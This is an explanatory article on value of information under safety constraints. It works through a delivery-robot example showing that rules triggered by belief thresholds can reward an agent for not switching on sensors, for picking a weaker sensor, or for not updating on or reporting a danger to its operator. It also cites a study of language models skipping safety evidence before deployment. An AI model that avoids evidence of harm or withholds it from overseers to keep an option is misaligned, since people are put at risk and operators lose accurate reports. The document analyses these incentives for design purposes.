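# When Safety Constraints Reward an Agent for Not Knowing About Harm

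## Hidden states, beliefs and safety constraints

In the study of decisions under uncertainty, a safety constraint is a limit on the harm that an agent may cause or risk causing while it pursues some other goal. The agent can be a person, a firm or a machine. Such limits appear in building codes and in the programs that plan a robot's movements. Designers and regulators add them where the goal does not include avoiding the harm.

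Most agents cannot see directly whether an action will do harm. They have to estimate it, and they can often choose how closely to look. If the permitted actions depend on what the agent believes, or the penalty depends on what somebody later finds in the records, then looking can take away an option the agent would otherwise have kept. *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) describes a manager who must repair a structure whenever its probability of failure is too high. If the manager would rather bear the risk than pay for the repair, and the present estimate is just below the limit, the manager can rationally turn down a free inspection or even pay to prevent one. Whether a constraint creates this incentive depends on its exact form.

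### A robot with two routes

In this invented example, a delivery robot can take a short route for a reward of 10 or a detour for a reward of 4. A person is working on the short route with probability 0.08. Taking the short route when the person is there causes a harm of 1, and the harm is 0 in every other case. The reward does not depend on harm. Before choosing a route, the robot can switch on a sensor without reducing its reward. The sensor sounds an alarm with probability 0.8 if the person is there and 0.2 if not.

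The hidden state is whether the person is there, a fact that affects the outcome but the robot cannot see. The alarm or its silence is an observation, which the robot can perceive and whose probability depends on the hidden state. The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the hidden states. Because there are only two states, a single number describes the belief, and that number is 0.08 before the sensor turns on.

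Bayes' rule turns an old belief and an observation into a new belief. For each state s, multiply the old probability b(s) by the probability of the observation o in that state, then divide by the total over all states, so that the new probabilities sum to 1:

b′(s) = P(o | s) b(s) / P(o), where P(o) = Σₛ P(o | s) b(s)

For the robot there are four combinations of state and observation.

| | Person on the short route | Nobody there | Total |
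|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064 | 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.184 | 0.248 |
| Silence | 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 | 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.736 | 0.752 |

The alarm therefore sounds with probability 0.248. After an alarm, the robot's belief that someone is there rises to 0.064 / 0.248, or 0.258. This is roughly triple its earlier estimate, but the route is still clear after almost three in four alarms. After silence, the belief falls to 0.016 / 0.752, or 0.021.

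Weight the two later beliefs by their probabilities and the result is 0.064 + 0.016 = 0.08, which is the belief the robot started with. The same holds for any sensor and any starting belief. Write b′ₒ for the belief after observation o, and average over all the observations that might occur:

Σₒ P(o) b′ₒ(s) = Σₒ P(o) · P(o | s) b(s) / P(o)

= b(s) Σₒ P(o | s) = b(s)

The last step needs only that the probabilities P(o | s) sum to 1, which they do because some observation must occur, counting silence as one. Pozzi and colleagues describe measuring as trading the agent's present belief for a random draw from a distribution whose mean is that belief. The robot can be sure that switching on the sensor will change its estimate of the danger, but it cannot expect the estimate to rise or fall on average. If it expected either, its present belief would already be wrong.

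A perfect sensor sounds exactly when the person is there, so the alarm has probability 0.08. The later belief is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it doesn't, and the average, weighted by probability, is again 0.08. A better sensor spreads the later beliefs farther from the present one.

All this assumes that the robot knows the sensor's error rates. Pozzi and colleagues concede that an agent may well do better without a sensor if it trusts the sensor too much or misses a systematic bias in it. They set that case aside as a fault in the agent's model, and the incentive to stay ignorant does not depend on such a fault.

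### Acting step by step

The robot chooses a route once. The standard model for longer problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP has sets of states, actions and observations, and three functions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The observation function O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a leads to state s′. The agent starts from an initial belief, acts, collects its reward, receives an observation of the new state and acts again. It aims for the highest expected total reward, usually discounted so that later rewards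 count for less.

Because the state may change between observations, the update has an extra stage. The agent first carries its old belief through the transition probabilities and then reweights the result by the observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. Only the goal looks different. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall at either end stops the agent. Not seeing the goal is evidence about where the agent is, just as silence is evidence for the delivery robot. If the agent starts with a belief of one third on each ordinary square, moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs across the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief that it is on the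 easternmost square rises to 0.74.

Two features of the model matter for the question of ignorance. First, it does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Switching on a sensor counts as an action, and an agent that drives into a dead end also learns that the road ends there. Second, the agent has two separate parts, a state estimator that computes the belief and a policy that picks an action based on it. The policy can decide whether to look, but it can't change how the estimator computes the belief from what is observed.

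The agent can only weigh an action by its average reward under the belief, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues noted that this looks odd because the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing" that it is in a good state. They answer that a correct estimator produces beliefs that match how often each state occurs, so this average is the true expected reward. Their argument is sound, but it covers only averages. A rule that depends on belief in another way, such as one that forbids an action once a probability crosses a threshold, needs a separate justification.

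A constrained POMDP adds a safety cost, a number assigned to harm and kept separate from the reward. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) defines reward and cost as two functions of the true state and the action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost, calculated from the start, stays within a limit d. Because the cost depends on the true state, a robot that drives into a person incurs the cost whatever it believed at the time.

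Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer could subtract harm from the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) follows Ray and colleagues in arguing against this, because it is hard to balance performance and safety properly in a single number. With a separate limit on harm, called a cost budget, the designer decides how much harm is tolerable and need not decide how much reward would offset it. But the agent then has no reason to cause less harm than the limit allows. The paper even criticizes a rival method for being so pessimistic that it leaves part of the cost budget unused, since an agent that used the whole budget might earn more reward.

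### What an observation is worth

The value of information is the best expected reward the agent can achieve with an observation minus the best it can achieve without it, under the same constraint. For the unconstrained case Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the usual formulas. If NB(a, θ) is the net benefit of action a when the unknown quantity is θ, then perfect information is worth

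E[maxₐ NB(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)]

and imperfect data Y are worth

E[maxₐ E(NB(a, θ) | Y)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)]

where E stands for the average. In the first term of each formula the agent learns and then chooses; in the second it chooses on the average alone. An example of Pozzi and colleagues, who count losses instead of benefits, has two states and three actions. The first action loses 0 in one state and 6 in the other, the second loses 1 or 4, and the third loses 4 or 2. If the states are equally likely, the second action is best, with an expected loss of 2.5. An agent that learned the state beforehand would take the first action in one state and the third in the other, and would lose 1 on average. Perfect information is then worth 1.5.

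The value of free information is never negative without a constraint, but it can be negative with one, because the same constraint may leave the agent with different options after it has looked. Information avoidance means declining free, relevant information because its value to the agent is negative. The opposite distortion is overvaluation, where the agent gives up more to get information than the improvement in its decisions justifies, because the information may lift a constraint.

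Without a constraint, the sensor has no value to the delivery robot. The short route gives a reward of 10 and the detour gives 4 whether or not anyone is there, so an alarm would never change the robot's choice. Any value the sensor has for this robot, positive or negative, therefore comes from the constraint.

### Where the limit applies

In their work on robot planning, *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) explain that a cost limit on an agent with hidden states involves two averages. One is taken over the hidden states, using the belief at a given moment, and the other over the observations that may still arrive. It matters a great deal whether the limit applies after both averages or after only one.

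An expected-cost constraint, such as the one in the constrained POMDP above, applies after both. It limits the average true safety cost, which the agent computes once, before making any observation. Observations that would make harm unlikely can therefore offset others that would make it likely.

A belief-threshold constraint applies after only the first average. It forbids an action whenever the agent's current probability of harm exceeds a set level. Pozzi and colleagues, who call this an "epistemic constraint", give the example of a building code that keeps a structure closed to the public while its probability of failure is too high. They distinguish it sharply from an ordinary prohibition on some action in some state, which is easy to build into the agent's losses by making the loss for that combination infinite. No table of losses for states and actions can reproduce a rule that depends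 on the agent's belief.

A chance constraint requires the probability of a violation to stay below a set tolerance. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) divides work on constrained POMDPs by whether it limits expected cost or the probability of violation. For the delivery robot, the two kinds of limit are equivalent if both apply at the start, because harm is either 0 or 1 and its expected value is its probability. They differ when harm varies in size or accumulates over several steps.

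Any of these limits can also apply more than once. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) requires the agent to meet an expected-cost constraint at the start and again at every belief it may later reach, counting the cost it has already accumulated.

A detection-only cost applies only if someone observes or records the harm, so an accident that leaves no trace in the log adds nothing to the agent's total cost, even though the injury is the same.

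### Not looking, not inferring, not telling

An agent can fail to act on a danger in several ways, and only some of them are information avoidance. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research on people, sets two conditions for deliberate avoidance. The person must know that the information is available, and must be unwilling to take it even for free. An instructor who leaves students' ratings unopened meets the first condition only if they know the ratings are in. In the experiments in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), language models choose whether to inspect safety evidence before they deploy a system. A model that skips the evidence only because retrieving it loses points does not meet the second condition. The delivery robot's sensor is free so that its choice not to look cannot be explained this way. People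 may also avoid news because it would hurt to hear it, which much of the review discusses, but the robot's reward includes no such motive.

In the simplest case, the robot doesn't observe. It leaves the sensor off, and its belief stays at 0.08. A less obvious case is when the robot observes but doesn't infer. The sensor is on and the alarm has sounded, but the robot goes on acting as if the probability were 0.08, when Bayes' rule puts it at 0.258. Golman and colleagues count this as avoidance too, since they include any mental process by which someone escapes the conclusion an unbiased reading of the evidence would support. An agent with some influence over its own estimates can do this, but an ideal POMDP agent cannot, because its estimator updates the belief whether or not the result is convenient.

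Withholding information from others is different from avoiding it. If the robot hears the alarm, correctly arrives at 0.258 and tells its operator nothing, it has the information but the operator doesn't. Such silence is not always a fault. *Trilemma* (2026) studies AI agents that have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing their task. One agent, which knew a user's private reasons, gave up its task and sent no message, reasoning that any answer would be either false or a breach of confidence.

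The three cases may look identical to an operator who sees only the route and an empty incident report, but the operator could distinguish them using the robot's own records. If a sensor stayed off, the records contain no reading from it. If the robot neglected an inference, they contain an alarm and an estimate that did not change. If the robot concealed the danger, its internal estimate is correct, but its report omits the danger.

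## Why a limit on expected harm gives no reason to avoid information

An agent would turn down free information only if it expected to gain by staying ignorant, and under a limit on expected harm it has nothing to gain that way. The shorter of two proofs uses the fact that an agent can always ignore what it learns. The longer one assigns a penalty to each unit of harm, and it also shows why an observation sometimes has no value.

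### Ignoring the signal

Suppose the delivery robot has a policy that meets the limit with the sensor off. If it switches the sensor on but ignores the result, it can follow the same policy and take each route exactly as often as before. The sensor doesn't affect where people are, so the chance that someone is on the short route also stays the same. Reward depends on the route, and true harm depends on the route and whether someone is on it, so neither average changes. The robot therefore still meets the limit and earns the same average reward.

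Write R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected true cost and d for the limit. If Π₀ is the set of policies available without the observation and Π₁ the set available with it, every policy in Π₀ has a copy in Π₁ with the same R and the same C. Therefore

max { R(π) : π in Π₁, C(π) ≤ d } ≥ max { R(π) : π in Π₀, C(π) ≤ d }

The value of information is the left side minus the right side, so it cannot be negative. The argument also works over many steps, since an agent can ignore a free observation at each one. It also covers a chance constraint on true harm, provided the constraint applies only at the start, because the copy reproduces every probability involving states and actions.

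The agent can usually do better than copy. If the robot's limit on expected harm is 0.05, then without a sensor it cannot take the short route every time, because that would cause an expected harm of 0.08. It can take the short route with probability 0.625, which brings the expected harm to exactly 0.05 and the expected reward to 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 4 = 7.75.

With the noisy sensor, the robot does best to take the short route after every silence, since this allows the most short trips per unit of harm. Doing so causes a harm of 0.016, which leaves 0.034 of the permitted 0.05 for alarms. Always taking the short route after an alarm would add 0.064, so the robot can take it after 0.034 / 0.064, or 53%, of alarms. It then uses the short route on 88% of all trips and earns 9.30. With a perfect sensor, the robot can take the short route harmlessly whenever the route is clear, which leaves the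 entire allowance for trips when it knows that somebody is there.

| Sensor | Chance of short route after silence | Chance of short route after alarm | Expected harm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 (no signal) | 0.625 (no signal) | 0.05 | 7.75 |
| Noisy | 1 | 0.531 | 0.05 | 9.30 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 9.82 |

Expected harm is the same in every row. The robot uses better information only to earn more reward, and with a perfect sensor it knowingly drives into a person on one trip in twenty, which the constraint permits. A designer who wants the sensor to make people safer also has to lower the limit. With a perfect sensor and a limit of zero, the robot would still earn 9.52, compared with 7.75 with no sensor and a limit of 0.05.

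### Better and worse sensors

The copying idea is much older than constrained POMDPs. The statistician David Blackwell used the word "experiment" for anything that yields an observation whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, takes up a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, an agent with A can attain every list of expected losses, one for each hidden state, that it could attain with B. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* describes this as the set of results attainable with A containing the set attainable with B. The definition suits a constrained agent, which has to consider reward and harm together. If every attainable pair of reward and harm remains attainable with more information, the best pair within the limit does too.

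The same idea lets us compare two sensors. In *The Value and Cost of Information*, Tamuz (2026) calls one signal a garbling of another if an agent could produce it from the other by adding random noise, with no further information about the state. A robot with the perfect sensor could flip each reading with probability 0.2, and the result would behave exactly like the noisy sensor. The robot can therefore do anything with the perfect sensor that it can do with the noisy one, so the perfect sensor's 9.82 could not have been lower than the noisy sensor's 9.30.

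Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, that if A is at least as good as B in every decision problem, then B is a garbling of A. In 1951 Blackwell proved this for two hidden states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction. Many pairs of sensors have no ranking. For example, one sensor might give false alarms but never miss a person, while another misses people but never gives a false alarm. Neither is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the decision.

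### A price on harm

For the second proof, drop the limit for a moment and charge the robot a fixed price λ for each unit of expected harm. If it believes with probability p that someone is on the short route, that route is worth 10 − λp and the detour is worth 4. Each is a straight line when plotted against p. The robot picks whichever is higher, so the best it can do is

V(p) = max(10 − λp, 4)

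This is the upper edge, or upper envelope, of the two lines. Such an edge is always convex, meaning a straight line joining two points on it never passes below it. It stays convex when more actions add more lines or more hidden states turn the lines into planes.

Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function over several points is at least the value of the function at their average. Here the points are the beliefs the robot might hold after looking, and their average is its present belief b. So

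Σₒ P(o) V(b′ₒ) ≥ V(Σₒ P(o) b′ₒ) = V(b)

The left side of the inequality is what the robot expects if it looks before choosing, and the right side is what it expects if it does not. Pozzi and colleagues write the same proof in terms of losses. Their agent picks the lowest line, so the curve is concave and the inequality is reversed. This can confuse readers who move between the two literatures.

The result for a penalty on harm also holds for a limit on harm if the problem has strong duality. A policy that meets the limit causes expected harm of at most d, so its expected reward is at most λd plus the best value achievable with a penalty of λ per unit of harm. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best constrained reward, and strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds equals that reward. Looking never lowers the best value at any penalty, so it never lowers the lowest bound,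 and therefore never lowers the best constrained reward.

For the robot, the lowest bound occurs when the penalty per unit of harm is 75 without a sensor, 23.25 with the noisy one and 6 with the perfect one. These values are also the reward the robot would gain per unit of extra permitted harm. Raising the limit by 0.01 would earn it another 0.75 without a sensor, but only 0.06 with the perfect one.

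Strong duality needs a limit on an average and an agent that can randomise. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), which concerns agents whose measurements carry a cost, takes the result from Altman's 1999 work on constrained decision processes. In those processes, the expected cost is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. Zaccaria and colleagues prove strong duality for a simplified constrained POMDP in which the agent remembers only its recent history, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit. Strong duality can fail under other limits. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with a limit on peak cost, in which one action ends the episode for a reward of 4 at no cost and another continues it for a reward of 8 at a cost of one half. No Lagrange multiplier recovers the constrained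 optimum in this example. The copying proof doesn't use multipliers, so it still applies to a limit on the peak of the true cost if the limit is set in advance.

### Good's theorem

Once harm is included as a penalty in the robot's objective, the robot is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, and a theorem usually named after I. J. Good applies to it. His three-page note of 1967, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, answered a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose a probability is just a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. Then a racehorse's chance of winning given only its jockey is as correct as its chance given everything known about the race, and it is hard to say why anyone should use the second when betting. Good answered that if making an observation does not itself reduce an agent's utility, the agent expects to do at least as well by observing before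 it chooses as by choosing without the observation.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof, which comes down to one inequality about tables of numbers. Let f(j, k) be the entry for action j and outcome k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

An informed agent can pick the best action for each outcome, while an uninformed agent has to pick one action for all outcomes. The table shows the robot's choice at a price of 75. Each entry is the probability of an outcome times the value of the action after that outcome, and adding the entries for the chosen actions gives the agent's expected value.

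| | Short route | Detour | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | −2.32 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Silence | 6.32 | 3.01 | 6.32 |
| Total | 4.00 | 4.00 | 7.31 |

Without the sensor, the robot gets 4.00 whichever route it picks. With the sensor, it takes the detour after an alarm and the short route otherwise, for a total of 7.31. The gain disappears only when the same action is best after every outcome.

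Good also applied the theorem to evidence an agent already has. He argued that consulting one's own records is an observation like any other, so an agent should use them as long as doing so takes negligible time and effort.

He was not the first to prove the result. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes two unpublished pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey drew the convex curve and measured the gain as the gap between the curve and a chord above it. Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954.

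### What the proofs assume

In both proofs, the harm counted depends on the true state and the action. Suppose instead that a rule forbids the short route whenever the robot's belief exceeds 0.1. After an alarm the belief is 0.258, so the rule blocks the policy that the robot was supposed to copy. If only the accidents that the robot's sensor records count as harm, the robot can still copy the policy, but more harm is counted with the sensor on than off.

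Looking must also use up no reward and change nothing else. If running the noisy sensor used up 2 units of reward, the robot would get 7.30 with it on and 7.75 with it off, so it would leave the sensor off. Looking can change the state. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment and lights it to make sure it is dry, which uses it up. Looking can also change what other people do. Pozzi and colleagues mention an entrepreneur who would rather a fact stayed undiscovered, because it is useless to her but valuable to a competitor who would learn it too.

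Skyrms describes a stranger case, which depends on how an agent evaluates its own acts. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. In Skyrms's version, the agent may look inside the closed box first, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an act by what the act is evidence for. It knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and that taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. So it refuses to look. Refusing would be a mistake in Savage's theory, which Good's proof assumes, because there the probabilities of the states don't depend on which act the agent chooses.

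The copying proof requires that the limit apply once, in advance, and that the agent be able to carry out its plan. Ho and colleagues describe a rover choosing between a clear tunnel and a more rewarding one that is rocky with probability 0.5. Rocks cause 10 units of harm, and the limit on expected harm is 5. After a reading raises the probability of rocks to 0.8, the rover goes in anyway, at an expected harm of 8. Its plan still meets the limit because the opposite reading would have lowered the expected harm to 2, and the average of the two is 5. If the rover planned again after the bad reading, under the same limit, it would choose the clear tunnel. In a simplified version with numbers for the rewards, the original plan is worth 12 and heading for the safe option at once is worth 10. Starting on the original plan and then replanning is worth less than either. An agent that replans, or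 that faces a fresh check of the limit after each observation, cannot commit to ignoring a signal, so the copying proof does not apply to it.

Even an agent that never randomises can ignore an extra signal, so it never prefers no information to some. It can, however, prefer a worse sensor to a better one. Suppose a robot that cannot randomise has a harm limit of 0.05 and a sensor that never gives a false alarm but misses half the people. If it takes the short route whenever the sensor is silent, the expected harm is 0.04 and the reward is 9.76. With a perfect sensor, its only choices on the short route are to stop for people every time or never. Never stopping would cause an expected harm of 0.08, which is over the limit, so it has to stop every time and earns 9.52. The bad sensor's misses had the same effect as a coin toss. If the robot could keep the bad sensor and add the perfect one,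 it would lose nothing.

Finally, the agent's model has to be right. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example of an agent that overreacts to evidence. It can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or take a gamble that pays 20 in a good state and −30 in a bad one. The states are equally likely at first, and gambling makes sense only if the probability of the good state is above 0.6. A favourable signal should raise that probability to 0.5625, but the agent raises it to 0.625 and gambles. The signal is favourable eight times in nine, so the agent loses about 1.67 on average. Without the signal, it would have done nothing and lost nothing. Agents that underreact miss opportunities, but they are never worse off with the information than without it.

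Under a constraint, such an error can cause harm. If a robot assumes that its noisy sensor misses one person in fifty, but the sensor actually misses one in five, the robot would plan for an expected harm of 0.05 and cause about 0.056.

A wrong model gives the agent a motive to avoid information only if the agent expects its own mistake. Whitmeyer points out that some information always looks better than none when judged by the overreacting agent's own beliefs. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who firmly believes that a parasite is about to make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, so he has good reason not to look.

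### Full and partial observation compared

Zaccaria and colleagues measured how much a constrained agent gains from better observation in a longer problem. Their agent crosses a grid of 49 cells from the left edge to a goal on the right. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise in a random direction. The agent earns reward at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell, both discounted over time. Under partial observation, it receives one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", instead of its position. Many cells share the same label, and the label it receives is sometimes wrong.

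| Agent | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full observation, limit 0.692 | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Partial observation, limit 0.692 | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Partial observation, no limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |

Under the same limit, seeing the whole state raised the reward by about 0.74, or 21%. The fully sighted agent with the limit also earned more than the partly sighted agent without it, and caused roughly half as much harm. The partly sighted agent tended to keep to the edge of the grid, while the fully sighted one could use the central corridor.

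The full-observation figure is exact. The other constrained figure comes from an approximate planner, so the true best reward under partial observation may be somewhat higher than 3.426 and the gap somewhat smaller. Sampling error is negligible, with a standard error of 0.007 over 50,000 simulated runs. The team found the policy by searching over penalties for harm, then mixing a policy that met the limit with one that broke it, choosing between them at random at the start of each run. The theory already predicts the direction of the result, because an agent that sees the whole state could generate the five noisy labels for itself, so the experiment adds the size of the effect on one small grid.

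### When information is worth nothing

If the robot's limit is 0.1 instead of 0.05, it can take the short route on every trip, with an expected harm of 0.08 and a reward of 10, the most it can earn. Both sensors are then worth zero to the robot, as they were with no constraint, so it has no reason to refuse or use either one. If using a sensor reduced its reward even slightly, the robot would leave it off. It would go on hitting people on 8% of trips, even if it were given the readings anyway.

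The value of a small amount of information depends on whether the agent is close to changing its decision. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) gives conditions under which the marginal value of the first small amount is zero, positive and finite, or infinite. At a limit of 0.05, the robot without a sensor already divides its trips between the two routes, so almost any information is useful. A sensor that is right only 51% of the time in either state would add about 0.08 to its reward. At a limit of 0.1, even perfect information would add nothing to its reward.

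An expected-cost constraint therefore removes the agent's motive to avoid information, but it creates a motive to seek information only when the limit restricts what the agent would otherwise do. A designer who wants the robot to look for people on the route has to set the limit below 0.08, the expected harm if the robot doesn't look, or else require it to look.

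## Rules that forbid an action when harm seems too likely

Suppose we replace the delivery robot's limit on average harm with a belief-threshold constraint, which forbids the short route whenever the robot's current probability that someone is there exceeds 0.1. Its belief starts at 0.08, so it may take the short route, and it earns 10. If it turns on the noisy sensor, an alarm raises its belief to 0.258 and it has to take the detour, which earns 4. The alarm sounds on 24.8% of trips, so the expected reward falls to 0.752 × 10 + 0.248 × 4 = 8.51. With a perfect sensor, the alarm sounds on 8% of trips and the expected reward is 9.52. Using either sensor carries no direct penalty, and their stated error rates are correct, yet the noisy one lowers the robot's expected reward by 1.49 and the perfect one by 0.48.

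The robot hits someone on 8% of trips with no sensor. It would hit someone on 1.6% of trips with the noisy sensor and on none with the perfect one. A robot that maximises reward leaves both sensors switched off without breaking any rule.

### The jump at the threshold

As a function of the belief p, the most the robot can earn is

V(p) = 10 if p ≤ 0.1, and V(p) = 4 if p > 0.1

Under a fixed price on harm, the corresponding curve was convex, and Jensen's inequality then ruled out any loss from looking. This one is flat, drops by 6 at the threshold and is flat again. If the robot starts on the upper part, no observation can raise its reward, and an observation that carries its belief over the threshold lowers it by 6. The value of any sensor to this robot is therefore

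−6 × P(the belief after looking exceeds 0.1)

It makes no difference how far past the threshold the belief goes. The table shows sensors that are right equally often whether or not someone is there.

| Sensor is right | Belief after alarm | Chance of alarm | Expected reward | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | – | – | 10 | 8% |
| 51% of the time | 0.083 | 49% | 10 | 8% |
| 57% of the time | 0.103 | 44% | 7.35 | 3.4% |
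| 80% of the time | 0.258 | 25% | 8.51 | 1.6% |
| Always | 1 | 8% | 9.52 | 0% |

The robot loses nothing with the 51% sensor because that sensor's alarms are too weak to move the belief past 0.1. The 57% sensor is the worst in the table because its alarms are just strong enough to cross the threshold, and most of them are false. As accuracy improves from there, false alarms become rarer and the robot loses less. A more accurate sensor can therefore leave this robot worse off, even though the robot could imitate any of the less accurate ones by adding noise to the perfect one.

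Other sensors would lower the robot's expected reward more. One that never misses a person but gives a false alarm on 78% of clear routes would force a detour on about 80% of trips and cut the expected reward to 5.21. This is close to the largest possible loss. The robot's beliefs after a sensor reading must average 0.08, so the probability that they exceed 0.1 is below 0.8, and no sensor can lower the expected reward by as much as 4.8.

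The copying proof fails here because the rule blocks the policy that the robot would copy. Iskandar compares the set of policies that can respond to a signal with the set of constant policies, which choose the same action whatever the signal. The first set normally includes the second. The threshold removes "use the short route after every reading" from the first set but leaves "use the short route" in the second.

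Pozzi and colleagues suggest picturing such a rule as a team of policemen who keep a building closed whenever its estimated probability of failure is too high. The owner then has no rule about beliefs to follow, so her problem looks unconstrained. But the police also respond to inspections. If a result raises the estimate too far, they will close the building even if she disregards it.

A second decision-maker can have this effect even without a threshold. *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring* (Bolognani et al., 2018) describes a bridge whose owner decides whether to buy a monitoring system and whose manager decides whether to close the bridge after an incident. If the two would respond differently to the same readings, monitoring can have negative value for the owner, who would then pay to stop the manager from using it.

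### Looking to get the ban lifted

Now suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.12. The rule forbids the short route, so without the sensor the robot earns 4 and harms nobody. With the noisy sensor, silence has probability 0.728 and lowers the belief to 0.033, which makes the short route available. The expected reward rises to 0.728 × 10 + 0.272 × 4 = 8.37. The robot would give up as much as 4.37 in reward per trip to use the sensor, which would be worth nothing to it without the rule. Expected harm also rises, from 0 to 2.4%, because the sensor sometimes stays silent when somebody is there.

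That does not by itself show that the robot overvalues the sensor, since a designer might also accept some risk for a quicker route. For a fair comparison, suppose the designer subtracts 60 for each unit of harm. The short route is then worth 10 − 60p, which equals the detour's 4 at p = 0.1. At any given belief, the designer would pick the same route as the robot following the rule, but the two would still value information differently.

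| Starting belief | Sensor | Worth to the robot | Worth to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Noisy | −1.49 | 2.35 |
| 0.08 | Perfect | −0.48 | 4.32 |
| 0.12 | Noisy | 4.37 | 2.93 |
| 0.12 | Perfect | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| 0.12 | Detects one person in five, no false alarms | 5.86 | 0.10 |

From 0.12, the robot overvalues the noisy sensor by 1.44, the expected loss from the 2.4% chance of harm that it ignores. It values the perfect sensor correctly because there is no chance of harm with that sensor.

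The sensor in the last row misses four people in five. When it detects no one, which happens on almost 98% of trips, the robot's belief that someone is there falls only from 0.12 to 0.098, but that is enough to satisfy the rule. With this sensor, the robot would earn 9.86 and hit someone on 9.6% of trips. It would choose this sensor over the perfect one, and would not add the perfect one later, even though this sensor is almost worthless to the designer.

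Economists study the same choice when one person designs the evidence and another acts on it. In an example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The probability of guilt starts at 0.3. The prosecutor does best with an investigation whose incriminating result raises that probability to exactly 0.5. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent. The robot's sensor that detects one person in five works in much the same way, because it leaves the belief just inside the range where the rule allows the preferred action. If the judge would convict without an investigation, no investigation can help the prosecutor, just as no sensor can help the robot at 0.08.

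A rule that initially forbids an action can also encourage a search that the designer wants. Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, give the example of a household robot that must make sure people have what they need before they leave the house. A robot trained on reward alone might skip asking them if it could predict from other signs that they will need an umbrella. The team tested a simpler task, in which an agent searches several rooms for a hint about which of three floor markers to approach, then makes a guess it cannot take back. Guessing before it is certain counts as a failure, as does hitting a wall.

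The team trained its agent to imitate a planner that reasons about beliefs, and the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error, succeeded at most 5% of the time. One of them found the hint in nearly every run but never learned to use it. The team trained each method only once, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is very large. The agent in this task has no reason to avoid the hint, because the guess is forbidden from the start and only information can make it permissible. The delivery robot at 0.08 is different because it already has permission to act, and new information could only take that permission away.

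### A manager who has to repair

Pozzi and colleagues work through a similar case in which the agent bears part of the harm. A manager is responsible for a structure that may be damaged. If it is, it will fail unless the manager repairs it. A failure costs the manager three times as much as a repair. If P is the probability of damage and a repair costs 1, doing nothing has an expected loss of 3P, so the manager would choose to repair only when P is above 1/3. For society, a failure costs ten times as much as a repair, so regulation requires a repair whenever P is above 0.1. These probabilities are much higher than is usual in structural engineering because Pozzi and colleagues chose them to make their graphs readable.

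When P is between 0.1 and 1/3, the rule raises the manager's expected loss by 1 − 3P, measured in units of the cost of a repair. At P = 0.1, the expected loss jumps by 0.7, from 0.3 to 1. In general, if the manager's own threshold is P* and the imposed one is P̄, the jump is 1 − P̄/P*. It is zero when the thresholds are equal and approaches 1, the full cost of a repair, as the imposed threshold approaches zero.

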